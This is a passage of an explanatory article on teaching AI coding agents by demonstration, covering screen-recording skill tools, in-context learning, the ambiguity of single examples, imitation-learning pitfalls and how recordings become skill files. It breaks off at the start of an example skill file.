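# Teaching AI coding agents by demonstration: how they learn from examples and what can go wrong

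## What it means to teach a coding agent by showing

A coding agent is a language model that carries out tasks by reading and editing files, running commands and using other software. People mostly direct these agents by typing instructions. They can also teach by demonstration, which means giving the agent a worked example that a person has performed or chosen, so that it can handle similar tasks later. OpenAI added a recorder to Codex in June 2026, and Anthropic added one to Claude Cowork in July. Each turns a recording of someone working on a Mac into a written procedure. However, one example fits many procedures, and the agent has to choose one.

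### The agent and its context

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that turns one into an agent. Software around the model sends it a prompt that includes the user's request. The model outputs either a finished message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of calls. Claude Code runs on the same kind of loop. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it might fix failing tests by running them, reading the errors, searching for the relevant source files, editing those files and running the tests again.

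Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) included when the model generates output. For a coding agent, the context holds the conversation so far, the contents of files, the output of commands, saved notes and standing instructions. Its maximum size is called the context window, but models recall details less accurately as the context grows, even well before it reaches that limit. A long raw recording can therefore make recall worse even when it fits. Each new session starts with a fresh context, so nothing from earlier sessions carries over unless it is loaded from a file.

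A model adapts its behaviour to a demonstration in its input without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this in-context learning. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last when the examples are no longer in the input.

In-context learning and fine-tuning generalise differently. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on invented facts it could not have seen before. In one test, the material gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the questions gave the description and asked for the name. With all the material in its context, the model got nearly everything right. After fine-tuning on the same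 material, it scored close to zero because it kept choosing names that had appeared as answers during training. In-context learning had a smaller lead when the facts used nonsense words, and hardly any lead when the material gave only one fact about a category. The test most like a workflow was a preliminary one in which the model had to apply a made-up procedure for rewriting maths-like expressions to new combinations of rules. In-context learning did better there too, especially with few examples.

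In-context learning is not always better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on artificial grammars and found that fine-tuning did better for most models when the new cases came from the same grammar as the examples. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning often needs hundreds or thousands of examples before it generalises well, so this advantage doesn't help someone with only one recording.

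Because the weights don't change, the lesson has to be stored in a file, usually as a skill. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, that the agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. A trace is the recorded sequence of actions in a demonstration or in an agent's own run, along with any screenshots and data about the interface. Turning one or more traces into a skill is called skill induction.

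### Three ways of showing

The simplest way to show an agent a task is to record a workflow. A person does the task while software logs the clicks, the typing and what is on the screen. The person knows they are teaching and decides when the lesson starts and stops.

An agent's past runs can also serve as examples when they are brought back into its context, either whole or as a summary. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) cites a research system called AWM that extracts reusable workflows from agents' traces and retrieves them for new tasks. Commercial agents have similar features. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a Codex setting, off by default, that carries preferences, recurring workflows and project conventions from earlier conversations into new ones. Anthropic's Claude Code writes notes for itself based on the user's corrections, and loads the first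 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes at the start of every session. A user may well have switched such a feature on, but that doesn't mean they chose a particular rushed fix as the model for later work.

Users can also tell the agent to follow existing work. Anthropic's *Prompt library* recommends naming a file, test or pattern for the new code to match. One of Anthropic's sample prompts asks Claude to study the code that handles automatic notifications from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and then build a handler for the payment company Stripe "the same way". An edit can also serve as the reference. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched people style one layer of a map by hand and then ask a model to give a second layer, with different data, the same look.

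Users supply recordings and named references on purpose. They usually supply past runs without meaning to, and a past run counts as a demonstration in the sense above only if the user picks it out. Existing code is harder to classify, because an agent searching a project reads many files that nobody pointed it to, and anything in them can also serve as an example.

### Why people show instead of tell

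Li, Ning and colleagues write in *ALLOY* (2025) that people have "muscle memory" for routine web tasks but find it laborious to describe them in detail. Their prompts therefore tend to state the goal but leave out the steps. An agent that aims only at the goal may then book the cheapest flight for a traveller who always flies direct. Office work also requires knowledge that no model could have learned in training. Many workflows depend on internal tools, personal conventions or a required order of steps, which is why the desktop agent in *UI-Mate* (2026) has a recording mode.

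People don't always notice their own preferences. Someone who always puts the date first in a file name may never have thought of it as a rule until an agent puts the date last. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the guide to the Codex recorder, suggests recording a workflow when it is "easier to show than to describe", then advises users to review the finished skill and spell out hidden preferences such as naming conventions and default field values. The review is needed because a recording captures the date at the front of the file name but doesn't show that the user cares about it.

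Some direct evidence suggests that people would rather act than describe. Ziegler and colleagues gave 18 people, most of them data journalists, a map-making program that accepted both clicks and written requests. Only 181 of their 2,946 edits, about 6%, came from written requests. The researchers explain this as a shift from recall to recognition, since a menu shows users the possible edits and saves them from working out how to phrase what they want in a blank prompt box. I would be cautious about using this figure to argue for demonstration, because the participants were doing a task and had not been asked to teach it. Five participants came closer to teaching when they styled one layer and then had the model repeat the work on new data. Participants had very little patience with errors in that kind of delegation because they felt that almost any mistake would cancel the time saved.

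Demonstrations also help less when a task is easy to describe. Xing and colleagues tested an agent on slide-editing tasks and found that demonstrations helped when the written request was vague but made no difference when it was precise. A screen recording also leaves out the user's reasons, so Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* encourages users to talk while they record and explain why they skip a step or how they choose between two options.

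The idea dates from about the mid-1980s, when researchers were writing about programming by example. The field that grew from it, programming by demonstration, has a computer infer a reusable program from a user's actions. Its simplest product is the macro recorder, which plays back the same keystrokes every time. Research systems tried to do better by detecting repeated sequences, inferring loops and working out which values to generalise; Xing and colleagues trace this work through books by Allen Cypher (1993) and Henry Lieberman (2001). On the web, early systems such as CoScripter and Vegemite tended to break when a page changed its layout, and a later one, Rousillon, let users repair the recorded program as visual blocks. Li and colleagues blame the reliance on hand-written rules, which captured the structure of a user's actions but not their purpose. Few of these systems found wide use.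 A language model can make a reasonable guess at the purpose, so it copes better with a moved button, but it still has to decide which details of the recording matter.

### One bug report, five values

Suppose a developer's automated tests have just failed. The developer starts recording, opens the team's bug tracker and creates a report with a title, a link to the log of the failed run, an assignee (the colleague who is to fix it), the label "backend" and the priority "P2". The developer then saves the report and stops recording. OpenAI lists creating "a correctly configured issue" among the things worth recording.

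The agent has to work out which of the five values are parameters, which should change from one use to the next, and which are fixed. The title and the log link are surely parameters, since both describe one particular failure, and a model with ordinary background knowledge will probably get them right. The other three are harder to classify. The assignee might be whoever wrote the failing code, whoever is on call this week, or the same teammate every time. "Backend" might be there because the team only looks after server code, or because this test happened to exercise some. "P2" could be the tracker's default, a team rule for test failures, or the developer's judgement that this bug can wait a few days. The clicks are identical in every case. There are 32 ways to sort the five values into parameters and fixed values, even before working out how each parameter should change.

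The agent also needs to know when to use the procedure. Suppose next month's failing test exposes a security hole, and anyone can read the tracker. A security bug has to stay private until there is a fix, so the agent should tell the security team instead of following the usual procedure. It can't learn this from a recording of someone handling an ordinary bug. This limit belongs in the skill's description, which the agent uses to decide whether the skill applies, and which Anthropic caps at 200 characters.

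Overgeneralising means applying a demonstrated procedure to a case where the user would not want it, such as filing the security bug in public. Over-literal copying means repeating incidental details of the demonstration, such as labelling a website layout failure "backend" or pasting in last month's log link. An agent can make both mistakes in a single run, for example by posting the security hole publicly and assigning it to the wrong person because that person's name was in the recording.

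Both failures can come from an unintended pattern, an easily missed regularity in the demonstration that the user did not mean to teach. For example, the developer may not have searched for an existing report of the same failure because they knew there was none. A skill that reproduces the recording faithfully will then file duplicate reports in the tracker. In code, the pattern could be a bug or a shortcut in the file that the agent is following.

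A completion check, which confirms from the resulting state that the task was done, catches some of this. Here the agent would reopen the saved report and read back the five fields. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that without a check it can run, Claude stops when the work looks done. But a check can pass incorrect work if its definition of "done" is wrong. For example, if the skill wrongly fixes the priority at P2, a report marked P2 passes.

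Several kinds of evidence bear on how often any of this happens, and each covers a different part of the question. Theory can establish what any learner, however capable, cannot determine from a single example, but it gives no error rate for an actual agent. Experiments that run the same tasks with and without a demonstration do give rates, but on tasks that researchers chose partly because a program can score them. Other experiments plant a flaw in the example, or let the example go out of date, and count how often the agent follows it anyway. Much of that work uses code in a project's repository or the agent's own past runs as examples, so the results may not carry over to recordings that users make deliberately. Studies of people teaching can reveal what they forget to show, but usually have only a dozen or two participants. Reports from deployed use can prove that a failure happens outside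 the laboratory, but they seldom show how common it is, because people rarely write up successful runs.

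## Theory of what one example can teach

### Counting the readings

Each of the bug report's five values (title, log link, assignee, label and priority) may be fixed or a parameter, so one recording has 2⁵ = 32 readings, all of which reproduce it perfectly. Say the developer then records a second report, about a different failure, in which the title, link and assignee change but the label is still "backend" and the priority is still "P2". A value that changed must be a parameter, so only the label and priority remain undecided, which leaves 2² = 4 readings.

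If a value changes even once between examples, it must be a parameter, unless the developer made a mistake, but no amount of repetition proves that a value is fixed. The choice of second example therefore matters a good deal. If the developer records another server failure while the same colleague is on call, only the title and link change, and eight interpretations remain possible.

Even this count is generous, because it reflects only whether a value changes, not how. A new name in the assignee field shows that the team doesn't always pick the same person, but not how it chooses.

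### What a repeated value is worth

Repetition can make it likely that "P2" is fixed, but can't prove it. Bayes' rule lets us calculate how likely. After some evidence, the odds of one explanation over another equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

Suppose the tracker offers k priorities and the agent initially assigns each the same probability. If the team always uses the same priority, the chance that all n recordings show P2 is 1/k, the chance that P2 is the one the team uses. If the priority varies independently from bug to bug, the chance is (1/k)ⁿ. The ratio of the two is kⁿ⁻¹, so n recordings of P2 favor a fixed priority over a varying one by that factor.

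With one recording, the factor is k⁰ = 1. The recording is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds still depend only on prior knowledge. With four priorities, two identical recordings favour "fixed" by 4 to 1, and three favour it by 16 to 1.

Prior knowledge still matters when there is more than one recording. If an agent starts out believing that the priority is three times as likely to vary as to be fixed, two matching recordings raise the probability that it is fixed to only 57%, and a third raises it to 84%. The agent is also less certain about several fields together than about each one separately. If the label has four options too, and the agent starts with even odds on both fields, two identical recordings make each field 80% likely to be fixed, but the chance that both are fixed is only 64%.

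The factor shrinks when one option is much more common than the others. If developers leave the tracker's default of P2 in place for 90% of bugs, each further recording favours "fixed" by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1, and it takes 28 recordings to reach the 16 to 1 that three recordings gave before. Two recordings of a rare choice are therefore much stronger evidence than ten of a default. The derivation also assumes that the recordings are independent, but two made on the same afternoon probably aren't. If one faulty server caused both failures, the second "backend" adds very little evidence.

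### How earlier systems chose a reading

SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits from its user, kept an explicit list of candidate programs, called a version space (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, 2001). A version space contains every program, in a language the designers have chosen, that agrees with all the examples so far. When a user opens a newly created file called expenses.doc, the space contains both "open the file named expenses.doc" and "open the most recently created file". Each new example removes the programs that would have done something else.

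In one SMARTedit example, a user wants to delete all the comments from a web page's source code, and starts by moving the cursor to the first comment and deleting it. Several programs fit that cursor movement, including moving to row 4 and column 21, moving forward 42 characters, moving to just after the word "sample", and moving to just before the marker that opens a comment. For the next comment, SMARTedit first guessed that the cursor should move to just after the letters "ample", with a probability of 36%, because the word "sample" happened to come before the first comment. The correct program, moving to just before the comment marker, came second with 26%. The user rejected the first guess and accepted the second, which gave SMARTedit another example. This ruled out "ample" and all the row and column programs, and on the third comment the correct program had a probability of 93%.

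The first error came entirely from the prior. All the surviving programs fitted the single example, so only the designers' assumptions could rank them. The designers had assumed that people search for strings of about five characters, which favored "ample", with five, over the marker that opens a comment, with four.

SMARTedit also discarded some incidental detail before it started to generalise. It compared the document before and after each action and ignored the keystrokes in between, so corrected typos and cursor overshoots did not affect what it learned. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this method also loses useful evidence. For example, a user who opens the search box is very likely searching for a string, but SMARTedit ignored that clue.

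With fewer candidate programs, a learner needs fewer examples, but the program the user wants is more likely to be missing. The same work quotes a standard bound from learning theory. More than (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples, where |H| is the number of candidates, are enough to ensure with probability 1 − δ that every candidate that fits the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. For the 32 readings of the bug report, an error rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, that comes to 65 examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a learner with good priors usually needs far fewer. But the users in the SMARTedit study didn't want to give more than one or two, so the learner has to rely mostly on its prior.

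Later systems either improved the ranking or let the user decide. According to *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026), FlashFill, the Excel feature that completes a column from an example, ranks the programs that fit, as SMARTedit did. Wrangler, a tool for cleaning data, and SUGILITE, which automates phone apps, rely on previews and confirmations from the user, an approach that researchers have since tested with users. SMARTedit was in between. It had a button for trying another guess, but it always made a guess first, however unlikely that guess was to be right. That design is reasonable when the worst outcome is a cursor in the wrong paragraph, but much worse for an agent that publishes bug reports.

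### Learning when not to act

*ValiAssist* describes a tool for programming teachers, who correct one piece of AI-written feedback and then want the same correction applied wherever it belongs. Tang and colleagues point out that a correction shows what to change but not when to make that change again. The bug report has the same limitation, since a recording of an ordinary bug fits the rule "do this for every failing test" whether or not the rule has an exception for security holes.

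The same Bayesian reasoning shows why more recordings barely help. Suppose 2% of failures expose a security hole, and the developer records cases picked at random from those where the procedure applies. Each recording has a 98% chance of showing an ordinary failure if the procedure applies to every failure, and a 100% chance if security holes are an exception. Each ordinary recording therefore favours the exception by 1/0.98, or about 1.02 to 1, and it would take 69 of them to reach the 4 to 1 ratio that the priority field reached with two. In practice, developers don't pick cases at random, and one who sensibly records a typical bug would show an ordinary failure under either rule, so the recordings contain no evidence about the exception.

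The developer could record a demonstration of the exception by starting to file a report, noticing the security hole, and contacting the security team instead. This only works for exceptions the developer thinks of in advance, and it would be faster to describe those in a sentence.

Experiments with people suggest the same. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired volunteers for a game of collecting coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see which shapes earned a point and which lost one. Some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learners gave the value of each of the eight kinds of shape. Language worked better than demonstration, and the difference grew as the rules became more complicated. People who learned from demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, for instance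 that all triangles were good when the real rule also depended on colour and fill. The difference from language on that measure was small and barely statistically significant. Still, an exception is the kind of extra condition that a simpler rule leaves out, and a learner who leaves it out will overgeneralise.

In a second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the shapes' colour, form and fill from the teachers, who could see only where the good shapes were. The chat messages became much less useful, while the demonstrations were about as good as before. Language helps only when the teacher can describe what matters, which a developer can't do for a habit they have never noticed.

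### Inferring the goal behind the actions

An agent that knew what the developer was trying to achieve could work out many of these exceptions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. It represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns the most reward.

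In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good and so fits anything the expert might do. They proposed choosing the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. They also preferred simple reward functions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains as a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few situations. Both preferences are priors, used like SMARTedit's preference for five-character strings to choose among explanations that fit the same demonstration.

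More data of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. In the bug-filing case, one developer might file reports because they want the bugs fixed, and another because company policy requires a record of every failure. Both file the same reports for months. Then a test fails once because of a network glitch and passes when rerun. Only the developer who has to record every failure files a report. An agent that has watched only ordinary failures can't tell which developer it is working for.

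### Showing and doing

So far the developer has just been working while the recorder runs. People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them, which can help the learner. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with even numbers. A random draw of three even numbers is equally likely to produce {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}, but a learner who sees the first set will probably conclude that "even number" means 2.

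The model builds up teaching in three steps. It starts with a person who is just doing the task and mostly picks efficient actions. An observer then sees a sequence of actions j and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each reward function R. Finally, a teacher picks sequences with probability proportional to P(R | j)^α, where R is the true reward function. When α is 0, the teacher chooses at random. As α grows, the teacher more often picks the sequence that best distinguishes the true goal from the alternatives, even if it is a slow way to do the task.

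People did roughly what the model predicted. In one experiment, 59 participants moved across a grid with three possible goals, and those who had to show a partner the right goal were more likely to take a route that ruled out the other two. In another, 58 participants crossed a grid where some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. The people who were showing visited more kinds of safe tile. They also revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task, but earned as many points. A standard learning algorithm that didn't account for teaching recovered the true rewards better from the showing runs.

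This is a reason to expect a deliberate recording to teach an agent more than a past run it finds in its memory. A developer who is teaching can search for duplicate reports even though they know there are none, or open the on-call schedule before choosing an assignee. These steps don't help the developer finish the task, but they show the agent what to check.

But people don't always teach this way. In the second shape-collecting experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, and the researchers concluded that most teachers taught simply by playing well. Teaching was also unusually easy for the participants in *Showing versus Doing*, because they knew exactly what their partner didn't know. A developer has to guess which parts of a task a coding agent will get right without being shown.

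Deliberate showing can also backfire if the learner mistakes it for ordinary work. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration carries special meaning only because both sides understand that the actor is trying to communicate. Without that understanding, the learner treats a second visit to the on-call schedule as another step to copy.

### Accompaniments mistaken for causes

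A learner can also predict every demonstrated action correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but only braking turns the light on, so when the network drives, the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to rely on cues such as pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

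If an imitator sees n details of a situation, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal explanations. Extra information can therefore make imitation worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. The networks then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it hadn't been trained on, but played worse. *Causal Confusion* also reports earlier work by other researchers, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

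Copying the previous action is a common enough form of this to have a name, the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) is about this problem. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a model that just repeats the last action can predict their actions very well but still drive terribly.

A screen recording contains many more details than the five fields. Twenty incidental ones, such as which browser tabs were open or which filter the tracker had on, allow 2²⁰, or about a million, causal explanations. The developer may have chosen "backend" because of the failing code, or the tracker may have filled in the label because its "backend" page was open. Unlike the driving networks, a coding agent already knows a great deal about how bug trackers and brake lights work, so it can dismiss most of these explanations immediately.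 The error rates from these experiments therefore don't carry over to coding agents, but the lesson about testing still applies. A skill can reproduce its own recording perfectly and still rely on the wrong detail, so it has to be tested on a new case where relying on that detail would give a different result.

*Causal Confusion* proposes two interventions to resolve the confusion. The learner can ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidate explanations disagree, or it can try out the candidates and see which earns more reward. De Haan and colleagues report that this approach needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, the most widely used method that relies on asking an expert. For the bug report, the learner could ask whether the developer would still choose "backend" if the failing test were in the website code. Trying out the candidates is less attractive when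 each trial files a real report.

### Adding words to a demonstration

Language can settle some of what a demonstration leaves open. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) presents a robotics method that tries to combine the two, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It starts from the idea that demonstrations show how to act while language specifies what is important. The robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Five features of its path might matter, such as the distance to the laptop or the angle of the mug. For each feature, the user may want more of it, want less of it or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where nothing matters.

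In Masked IRL, the robot represents its surroundings as 19 numbers, and a language model marks which of them are relevant to the user's instruction. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the arm and the laptop. Masked IRL keeps the other numbers, because deleting them would let a single mistake by the language model permanently remove something essential. During training, it randomly changes the numbers marked irrelevant, one at a time, and penalises the learned reward function if its output changes. The reward function learns to ignore those details but can still use one if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

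This method did up to 15% better at judging which of two paths the user would prefer than an earlier method that only gave the learner the instruction as an extra input. The earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. Deleting the unmarked numbers worked well when the markings were perfect, but poorly when the language model made them.

Hwang and colleagues also tried incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table", so the language model had to infer the missing meaning from the demonstration. It compared the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points and looked for an object that would explain the detour. Over five rounds of tests, its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. These were easy cases because only one feature mattered in each, and each came with ten demonstrations.

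Comparing the demonstration with a default path would also work for office software. If the tracker sets new bugs to P3 and the developer changed this one to P2, the change was deliberate and needs a reason. If P2 was already there, we learn almost nothing from the developer leaving it alone. The finished report is the same in both cases, but a recorder that stores the clicks can distinguish them.

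The language model's mistakes were mostly marking irrelevant numbers as relevant. With clear instructions, it never missed a relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With incomplete instructions, nearly half were. A coding agent that made this kind of mistake would copy examples too literally, keeping details it should drop.

### Copying inside the model

Masked IRL trains a new reward function on its demonstrations. A coding agent usually only reads demonstrations, so what it learns from a recording depends on how a language model uses text earlier in its context. The best-understood mechanism is a kind of copying. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, small components that let the model use earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict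 that whatever followed it last time will follow it again.

Copying from an example takes two steps, in two layers of the model. Suppose the text of the recording contains "Priority P2", and treat each word as one token. As the model reads this, a head in an early layer stores at "P2" the information that the previous token was "Priority". Much later, the agent writes "Priority" in a new report. An induction head in a later layer then uses the stored information to locate "P2" and raises the probability that "P2" comes next, whether or not P2 suits the new bug.

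Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads were the main source of in-context learning. In small models, they had found that the heads appeared at the same point in training that the models got better at using context. Later work confirms parts of this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same two-layer mechanism and its abrupt appearance during training. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models that were predicting patterned sequences of made-up tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) dropped to chance, while the one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance.

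The broader claim hasn't held up so well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Researchers can extract it from certain attention heads while a model reads examples. If they then add it to the same model's computations on a prompt without examples, the model will still do the task. Each test prompt had ten worked examples and one new case. Disabling function-vector heads seriously hurt performance. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt performance no more than disabling random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads stayed on.

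Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to what each side measured. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text, which isn't the same as measuring how well it learns a task from examples. Induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads for the token comparison, except in the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, and found no cases of the reverse, so learning to copy may help a model learn something more abstract.

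Models also copy in two ways. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads copy token by token while others copy whole words by meaning. Without the token-level heads, models could no longer repeat nonsense strings, but they could still translate and find synonyms. Without the meaning-level heads, they could repeat nonsense strings but had trouble translating and finding synonyms. The researchers also disabled a model's main token-level heads and asked it to copy a short Python loop that picked out every second item in a list. The model instead wrote a list comprehension, a more compact form of the same loop.

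The two routes matter for different parts of a demonstration. A log link or ticket number is close to a nonsense string, so the model has to copy it exactly or not at all. The model can reproduce a procedure from its meaning, in new words or a different programming style, but it may reproduce bugs as well. If the original loop picked the wrong items, a faithful paraphrase would too, and a reviewer comparing the two versions might not notice the shared flaw.

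All these experiments used models far smaller than those behind today's coding agents, and mostly short, artificial tasks. Function-vector heads mattered more in larger models within the range that Yin and Steinhardt tested, so models larger than those probably rely less on simple matching. But their prompts each contained ten examples, which gave the model much more to generalise from than a single recording does.

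### Inferring the task

Another line of work ignores the parts of the model and describes what it computes. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is an implicit form of Bayesian inference. On this account, training leaves the model with a set of possible tasks and a sense of how common each one is. The examples in the prompt make some tasks more probable than others, and the model's prediction is an average over all of them, weighted by those probabilities:

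P(output | examples) = Σ P(output | task) × P(task | examples)

Most of the support came from toy problems, though *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large models in practical settings. It describes what models do but doesn't establish that any part of the network performs these calculations. The prior is also hard to inspect. SMARTedit's designers could look up why it preferred "ample", but researchers have to infer a language model's preferences from its behaviour. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT models systematically favoured certain features when their examples fitted several rules.

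If the account is roughly right, even a learner with no defect can copy a single demonstration too literally. Take the priority field again, with four options and even odds between "fixed" and "varies". One recording that shows P2 leaves those odds unchanged. But P2 is still the most probable value for the next bug, because it is certain if the field is fixed and has a 25% chance if the field varies. Its total probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%, against 12.5% for each of the others. An agent that picks the most probable value will choose P2 every time, despite having no evidence that P2 is a rule. The same holds for any nonzero probability of "fixed", as long as the agent has no information about what the new bug needs.

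Only strong evidence about the new bug can overcome this. Suppose the new failure has taken the whole site down. If priorities vary, P0 (the most urgent) is 90% likely and the other three share the remaining 10%. With even odds between the readings, P2 is still more likely than P0, at 52% to 45%. If the agent gives the "fixed" reading only a 25% chance, P0 is more likely, at 68% to 28%. The only difference between the two cases is the agent's prior belief about whether this team sets priorities by severity, which the developer could settle with one sentence while recording.

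## How a recording becomes a reusable procedure

A recorder has to turn clicks and screenshots into instructions that still work next month on a different bug. The software captures the actions, interprets each one, separates parameters from fixed values, and writes a skill. Later, an agent loads the skill, follows it, and checks the result. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides explain what users see at the start and end, while research papers give more detail about the middle. Both describe how a system's designers intend it to work, but are much weaker evidence of how well it works.

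### Making the recording

OpenAI added Record & Replay to the Codex app for macOS on 18 June 2026, according to its product change log, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). The user opens Plugins, chooses "Record a skill" from the + menu and edits a suggested prompt. Codex asks for permission to record, then logs the user's actions and the contents of windows until the user stops it. OpenAI advises users to state their goal and any inputs that might vary before recording. This is worth doing because a developer who types that the title, log link and assignee change every time reduces the possible readings of the bug report from 32 to four.

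Anthropic released Record a skill on 21 July, and *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported that evening that it was rolling out to subscribers. The user starts it from the + menu in Cowork, does the task as usual and clicks "Done", or "Discard" to delete the recording. Claude receives the screen video, clicks, typing and speech. A recording can last about 10 minutes, after which Anthropic sends Claude whatever the recorder has captured. If the task takes longer, the resulting skill could therefore lack the final steps, such as saving a report.

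Anthropic's recorder lets people explain themselves while they work, whereas OpenAI's guide asks for the explanation in the prompt before they start. Narration helps only if it adds something the recording doesn't show, such as why a developer rated a bug P2. In a reply to OpenAI's forum launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, one user complained that narration is often just "I klick here and then - there".

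Both recorders require a Mac. OpenAI's also requires Computer Use, a feature that lets Codex operate other apps by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. At launch, OpenAI's recorder was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, although Computer Use had reached the EU two days earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task*. The Codex app became part of a new ChatGPT desktop app on 9 July. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* places the recorder in ChatGPT Work, the part of that app for longer tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no new regions or platforms for the recorder up to 30 October. As of August, Anthropic offered its recorder on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but not on Free or Enterprise.

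### Interpreting each action

A click at a particular point on the screen means little by itself. *OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) explains how a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu turns clicks into instructions. SOP stands for standard operating procedure. The system has four modules, called Observe, Reason, Configure and Execute.

Observe monitors the mouse and keyboard and saves a screenshot just before each action takes effect, so the image shows what the person was looking at when they decided to act. It also logs each action's type, time and place in the sequence. For clicks, it stores the position and uses image recognition to find and crop the button, icon or menu item there. It combines consecutive typed characters into one text entry but keeps keys such as Enter and Tab separate.

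Reason then uses a model that can interpret images to write an instruction for each action. For a click, the model is given images of the screen before the click, the part the person clicked and, if available, the screen after the click. It describes the item, its position relative to its surroundings and the purpose of the click. For typing, it identifies where the text was entered, so "enter the recorded text" might become "type the project name into the project-name field".

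Reason does not look for a better way to do the task or plan new actions. If the developer opened the wrong menu and closed it again, both clicks would probably remain as steps until someone deleted them. SMARTedit avoided this problem by comparing the document before and after each edit, but a bug tracker has no single document to compare.

### Deciding what may change

In OmegaUse-SOP's Configure module, the user can mark recorded values as parameters, which change with each task, and add written rules, such as clearing a field before typing in it. Codex leaves more of this work to the model, which drafts a skill that lists its required inputs. The user can then correct the draft.

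Marking a value as a parameter doesn't guarantee that the agent will change it. During trials, an expert noticed that the model sometimes copied too literally, keeping a value from the instructions or earlier inputs even though the user had specified a different one. The expert added a rule that the user's values take priority, using the tilt of a solar panel as the example.

### Writing the skill

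A skill's SKILL.md file starts with a short block of metadata containing a description and a name of up to 64 characters. The instructions follow in ordinary text with simple formatting. The folder can also hold reference documents and scripts. According to OpenAI, a skill drafted by Codex covers when to use it, its inputs, its steps and how to check that the task worked.

Here is a skill that an agent might write for the bug report. R marks a line from the recording, and G marks a guess by the model. R+G means the recording shows the action, but the model guessed whether its value should change. The marks are not part of the file.

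```
     ---
G    name: report-failed-test
G    description: File a report in the team's bug
     tracker when an automated test fails.
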